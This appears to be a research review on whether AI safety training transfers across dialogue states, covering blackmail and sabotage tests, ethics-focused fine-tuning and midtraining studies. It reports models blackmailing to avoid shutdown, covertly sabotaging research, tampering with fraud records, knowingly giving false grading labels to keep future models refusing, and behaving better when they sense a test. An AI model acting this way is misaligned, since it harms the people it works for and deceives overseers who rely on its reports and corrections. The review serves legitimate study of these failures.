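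The agent kept most of the protection during further training for ability. After reinforcement learning on ordinary tasks alone, it completed 54.2% of them and avoided harm 64.3% of the time.

*AgentAlign* (2025) similarly treats the decision to act or refuse as depending on both the instruction and the available tools, and trains on both harmful and harmless instructions. *AgentBoundary* (2026) applies the principle to single steps within a task. Its training data fix unsafe steps and steps that refuse legitimate work because of alarming words, and leave good steps unchanged. With step-level labels, a dataset can include both a harmful and a harmless decision at the same stage of the same kind of task, which labeling only whole conversations can't guarantee.

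## Can a model behave safely in states its training never contained?

Even a well-chosen grid of training examples leaves gaps, where a model must rely on what it learned from those examples and from its earlier training. Anthropic studied this problem after its Claude 4 models misbehaved when working as agents in simulations, and *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes the results.

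Each test gave the model a goal, tools and an unethical way to protect the goal. In one, the model learned from company emails that it was about to be shut down and that the person responsible was having an affair, which it could use for blackmail. The other two tested whether it would sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The misalignment rate is the share of runs in which the model did the unethical thing. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same work, reports that Claude Opus 4 had committed blackmail in up to 96% of runs.

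Nobody asks for harm in these scenarios, so they measure an agent's own misconduct rather than refusal or resistance to prompt injection. They are still relevant to dialogue state because Claude 4's safety data consisted almost entirely of chats without tools, and the scenarios put the model in a very different situation.

### Falling back on pretraining

Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations for the misconduct. Safety training could have accidentally rewarded it, or training for other abilities could have encouraged it. Safety training could also have had gaps, leaving the model to fall back on expectations from pretraining, its initial training to continue enormous amounts of ordinary text. They now think this is largely responsible. On this account, the model treats the scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and acts as AIs in such stories often do.

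In a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often when the AI in the scenario had a randomly chosen name than when it was called Claude. Safety training seems to have tied good behavior partly to the Claude character, so the model lost some of the benefit when it played another character. But it still misbehaved quite often under the name Claude, so the name explains only part of the problem.

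The researchers also tried to change the expectations themselves. They trained a base model on 14 million tokens of fictional stories in which an AI follows the principles in Claude's constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should think and behave. They then fine-tuned it on ordinary chats. The stories were not about blackmail or the other test scenarios, yet the model misbehaved significantly less than one trained on the chats alone.

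Finally, Anthropic ran a scaled-down version of its later training on a smaller model. The misalignment rate fell slightly and then leveled off early. If safety training had been rewarding misconduct, we would expect the rate to have risen.

This evidence makes the fallback explanation plausible but doesn't establish it. Good stories could reduce misconduct whatever its cause. The scaled-down run concentrated on alignment data, so it provides little evidence about whether training in coding or other abilities caused the misconduct.

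Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) found something similar in a study of refusals, *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*. They trained small models to reason about safety policies by imitating larger ones. When the trained models gave unsafe answers, their activations were closer to those of the starting models than when they gave safe ones. Choosing the least similar of eight answers lowered attack success rates by 28.2% to 35.4% on average across three benchmarks. However, the starting models had already had instruction training, so the similarity doesn't show that the unsafe behavior came from pretraining in particular. Safe answers would also tend to differ from the starting model's simply because training had made them more likely.

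### Teaching reasons as well as actions

Kutasov and colleagues first tried training Claude Sonnet 4 on situations much like the tests. Claude generated tens of thousands of scenarios that offered an unethical way to reach a goal, and the researchers kept about 10,000 responses in which the model did not take it. Every example showed the right behavior in a dialogue state close to those in the tests, but the average misalignment rate fell only from 22% to 15%.

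The researchers then had Claude write new responses with extra instructions about ethics in its system message, such as to be transparent and leave important decisions to humans. They removed these instructions before training. The new responses took the same kind of action as before but discussed the ethical reasons for it. Training on the best set lowered the rate to about 3%.

A third dataset moved the dilemma from the AI to the user. In these chats, which the researchers call *difficult advice*, Claude advises a user who could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or avoiding oversight. Claude uses no tools and has nothing at stake. In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks whether to let automated defenses act more freely without human approval. Claude discusses the trade-offs and leaves the decision to the people responsible.

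| Further training of Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Agent scenarios, right action | About 30 million | 15% |
| Agent scenarios, right action with ethical reasoning | About 29 million | About 3% |
| Larger set of the same kind | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice about users' dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |
| Advice without the final rewriting step | Not stated | 19% |

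The advice data matched the scenario data's best result with about 1/28 as many tokens. According to the post's introduction, the advice data reduced misalignment to zero, but the post's later comparison of variants implies about 1%.

Most of the effect came from the final rewriting step, in which Claude received each draft conversation with the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote the response to follow it more closely. Without this step, the rate was 19%, so chats about dilemmas had little effect on their own. The quality of the answers mattered far more than whether the training situations resembled the test.

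Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching the reasons for good behavior works better than demonstrating it alone. The reasons in these datasets appeared in the visible answers because the model's separate reasoning mode was off. But rewriting the answers may also have improved the advice in other ways, and none of the experiments used equally careful answers without ethical reasons.

A small outside test suggests that such a control would be useful. De la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, trained a model to put its answers to mathematics questions in a box, and checked whether it also boxed answers to other questions. It did so 10.3% of the time after training on examples alone and 94.5% of the time when each example began by stating that the model always boxes its answers. Replacing that statement with a neutral sentence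 about the question belonging to a larger set still gave 62.5%, so much of the gain came from something the researchers could not explain.

### Why the advice data matters for dialogue state

Training on the advice data changed what the model did as an agent with tools, emails to read and its own shutdown at stake. Under a purely state-bound rule, training in chat should have improved behavior mainly in chat. In terms of the coverage bound, the slack between these two situations must have been small for whatever the advice taught. The 19% result strengthens this argument and shows that something in the answers transferred, because nearly the same chats with weaker answers didn't transfer well.

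A few million tokens of this tool-free chat nearly eliminated the misconduct, so the lack of tools in the original data can't fully explain Claude 4's failures. The gap may have been in content as much as in dialogue state, because the earlier chats may have taught Claude to decline harmful requests but not how to weigh its goals against other people's interests.

None of this shows that state-bound learning is impossible. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, built a model that learns in this way. They describe its behavior as a weighted mixture:

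π(y | x) = Σ wᵢ πᵢ(y | x)

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, each πᵢ is a fixed way of behaving, and wᵢ is its weight. The researchers gave a small Gemma model two such behaviors. One answered questions labeled A and refused those labeled B, while the other did the reverse. They then used reinforcement learning only on questions labeled A, which shifted nearly all the weight to the first behavior. Accuracy rose from 40% to 63% under label A and fell from 40% to zero under label B, even though the questions were the same under both labels.

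The experiment shows that a model can improve in one state and fail completely in another, even when it is able to do the task in both. The researchers built this split on purpose, so the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training produces one.

### Tools that the model never needs

Kutasov and colleagues also tested an easier way to vary the training states. They started with reinforcement learning on chats that mostly contained a harmful request or a jailbreak, with no system message or a short one. To some of these chats, they added tool definitions and longer, more varied system messages, including some that described a situation in which helping might be acceptable. The user's message stayed the same, and the tools were never useful for answering it.

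The model's scores on the agent scenarios improved faster when training included these altered chats. The post's introduction says the chats "substantially reduced agentic misalignment," but its results section calls the improvement "small but significant." The second description is safer because the experiment compares how quickly models improved during training, and the text gives no final rates.

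The improvement also can't be attributed to the added tools alone, because the system messages changed at the same time. Testing each change separately would show whether tool exposure during safety training matters by itself. Repeating the experiment with Rodríguez and colleagues' refusal tests would also help, because reducing an agent's own misconduct doesn't necessarily restore the refusals lost when tools are available.

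### Good results near the training data

Training on scenarios close to a test can make the test a poor guide to behavior elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached a blackmail rate near zero after training on artificial scenarios like those in the tests. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or the Claude 4.6 models. These models differ in many ways, so their scenario training may not be the only reason for the gap.

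A more controlled comparison gave a similar result. Kutasov and colleagues ran an older version of Anthropic's broad automated alignment assessment on the experimental versions of Sonnet 4. The version trained on 3 million tokens of advice scored best overall on misaligned behavior, ahead of the versions trained on the smaller and larger scenario datasets.

Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail test. But Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 trained on similar scenarios, so their scores are weak evidence of how they behave in unfamiliar states. The later models didn't train on those scenarios, so their scores are better evidence of generalization. Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 still helped with some misuse in graphical interfaces, despite the improved training.

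### Principles at other laboratories

*Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes how OpenAI taught safety rules directly to its early reasoning models. A model first wrote answers with the relevant safety policy in its prompt, and its reasoning referred to that policy. OpenAI then removed the policy from the prompt and trained the model on the reasoning and answers, so that it learned to recall the rules. Next, OpenAI used reinforcement learning to reward answers that a grader with access to the policies judged to be good. OpenAI reported strong generalization to unfamiliar safety situations, but its main published results cover jailbreaks and wrongful refusals rather than agents.

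Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, compared a version of this approach with one closer to Anthropic's. They trained open Qwen models on documents that discussed a set of principles and the reasons for them, then fine-tuned the models on single-turn conversations that followed those principles. In agent scenarios with tools, the average misalignment rate fell from 68% to 5% for Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% for Qwen3-32B. Fine-tuning on conversations with written reasoning, but without the documents, lowered the rates to 48% and 14%, respectively.

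This extends the result to models from another company, although researchers connected with Anthropic ran the experiment. The principles also discussed self-preservation and the fear of being replaced, which are central to the tests, so the content resembled the tests more closely than the dialogue state did. With much more fine-tuning data, the method without documents matched the method with them on Qwen3-32B.

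Li and colleagues also compared explaining a set of rules with adding more detailed ones. Both reduced misalignment, but explanations did more to prevent models from reinterpreting their safety rules to justify a harmful action. Qwen2.5-32B did this in 20% of cases with the basic rules, 12% with more detailed rules and 2% with explanations.

*Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026), from OpenAI, provides evidence that is closer to refusal. The researchers trained a model with reinforcement learning, using 5% of the data to reward traits such as honesty, fairness and openness to correction in conversations. A comparison model had the same amount of training on standard data alone. The first model did better on 44 of 53 other tests, by an average of 9.1 percentage points across all 53. Its gains were statistically significant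 on 30 tests and its losses on three.

The tests on which the model improved included AgentHarm, which gives it harmful tasks and tools. It also improved on a test of deceptive tool use, even though Jagadeesh and colleagues had not explicitly trained the traits during tool use. When they limited the special data to health conversations in another experiment, the model still improved on 17 tests unrelated to health. These results are hard to explain if the model learned only how to behave in the training states. They don't show whether the model now refuses as reliably with tools as in chat, because the researchers didn't compare the same requests in both settings.

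Unsafe behavior can also transfer to new situations. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) used reinforcement learning on tasks where breaking a rule could earn more reward than following it. Safe behavior learned in training carried over to new tasks, scenarios, wording and limits on what the agent was allowed to do. Rule violations that had earned reward in training also appeared in new tasks and scenarios.

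### When principles fail to transfer

OpenAI got a much weaker result from documents about well-behaved AIs. In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026), researchers trained a model similar in size to o4-mini on about 340 million tokens of fictional scenarios in which AIs chose the aligned action, and trained a second model on scenarios in which AIs chose the misaligned one. Both models then received training in mathematics, coding and reasoning, but no safety training.

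The documents changed the models' answers to multiple-choice questions that closely matched the documents' content. In realistic chats, the two models scored about the same on most tests, and in agent tasks neither differed significantly on average from a model trained without such documents. On one chat benchmark, the model trained on misaligned examples behaved better than the other.

The exception was the blackmail test, where the model trained on aligned examples did better. Anthropic's strongest results from documents also come from blackmail. Kutasov and colleagues reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% with a large set of constitutional documents and positive stories. Blackmail may therefore be unusually easy to influence in this way, so success on it is weaker evidence of a general change. But the two companies used different documents and different later training, which could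 also explain why their results diverged.

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, found that a small number of later examples can override principles learned from documents. They trained a model on 190 million tokens about a fictional charter for choosing ships' crews, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 choices where the crew favored by the charter was also the cheapest. In tests where the charter favored a more expensive crew, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the fine-tuning examples with ones that favored the lowest price lowered this to 13%.

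In chat, the two versions of the model explained and endorsed the charter about equally well. So a model's account of its principles in one dialogue state is poor evidence that it will follow them in another.

The documents also gave only partial protection where examples were missing, and they helped far less than examples did. After fine-tuning on examples of five of the charter's seven rules, GLM-4.5-Air followed the other two 53% of the time if it had read about them and 19% if it had not. For a Gemma model with 27 billion parameters, the figures were 37% and 26%.

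There may be a deeper reason why safe behavior generalizes poorly to new tasks. Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, studied a simple control problem in which each task Q has a best controller K(Q), the rule for choosing actions. They measured how sharply the controller can change between tasks:

sensitivity = largest value of ‖K(Q₁) − K(Q₂)‖ / ‖Q₁ − Q₂‖

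The ratio divides the difference between two controllers by the difference between their tasks. Slutzky and colleagues proved that in many cases this ratio is higher when the controller must also withstand disturbances. A small change in the task then requires a larger change in behavior, so a program is more likely to make mistakes on tasks between its training examples.

They found the same pattern with a Llama 3.2 agent that managed customer records. The agent imitated a safe teacher and an unsafe one about equally well on the training tasks, but it imitated the safe one less accurately on new tasks. Safety here meant avoiding forbidden situations and coping with disruptions, so the result may not apply to refusal. Still, it gives a reason to expect that safe behavior needs broader training coverage than ordinary competence does.

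Good behavior also has to survive later training. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of their documents and high-quality chats lasted through reinforcement learning, but this was a fairly easy test because its tasks were aimed at harmlessness. De la Fuente and Conmy used the alignment fine-tuning from *Model Spec Midtraining* and found that further fine-tuning on harmless data could erase the trained behavior without reducing the model's abilities. The behavior survived better when the model had also trained on the documents, or when the researchers had mixed the model's own ordinary answers into the alignment data.

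### New failures in summer 2026

Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, looked for misconduct beyond the original blackmail scenarios. They searched a wide range of simulated jobs for failures, then ran the resulting scenarios on models from several companies, usually 20 times per model. They describe four kinds of failure:

- *Covert sabotage.* An AI research assistant objected to an experiment that would change another model. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs and hid it in 11. Claude Opus 4.6 interfered without permission in 13 runs but told the team each time.
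- *Helping with fraud.* A company founder asked an agent to alter records that showed a suspicious payment to himself. DeepSeek V4 tampered with records in all 20 runs, GPT-5.5 in 13, Opus 4.6 in 8 and Opus 4.8 in 1.
- *False labels.* Claude models graded whether another model had followed its instructions. Some knowingly gave the wrong answer when the right one would help train future models to stop refusing requests they considered unethical.
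- *Coaching a whistleblower.* After company leaders told Opus 4.5 to drop a safety concern and its own messages to outsiders failed, it helped a hesitant employee raise the matter outside the company.

The labeling experiment gives the best evidence of a cause, because the transcripts and correct labels stayed fixed. Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label 74.4% of the time when the correct label would discourage refusals in future models, and 3.3% of the time when the wrong label would do so instead. A stricter definition of the labels greatly reduced the problem, and some models then declined to give a label, which was acceptable.

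Here the models seem to have acted on ethical principles, but in a way that deceived the people relying on them. Training a model to care about reasons may therefore create new risks if it doesn't also learn which actions those reasons permit. Lynch and colleagues can't confirm this because they didn't compare models with and without such training. They also chose transcripts about issues that Claude models tend to consider morally important, so the lower rates for other companies' models don't show that those models are more reliable graders.

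The fraud scenario is closest to ordinary refusal, because a user asked for something harmful partway through a job. In the main example, GPT-5.5 sent misleading notices to investors and altered the payment record, then refused to rewrite the board's minutes. In other runs, it recognized the fraud and declined earlier, so it was able to refuse sooner but did not always do so.

The study shows that a perfect score on the blackmail test doesn't rule out serious misconduct in other situations. Its results don't give reliable rates for real use or a fair ranking of models. Lynch and colleagues developed the scenarios by repeatedly testing particular models, which probably made those models look worse.

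Even the blackmail score may depend on whether a model thinks it is being tested. In the original 2025 case study, Anthropic found that the model misbehaved more when it stated that the situation was real. Lynch and colleagues cite a later experiment in which Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7% when researchers suppressed its internal signs of recognizing a test. Some of its good behavior seems to have depended on cues that it was being tested, which might be absent in real work.
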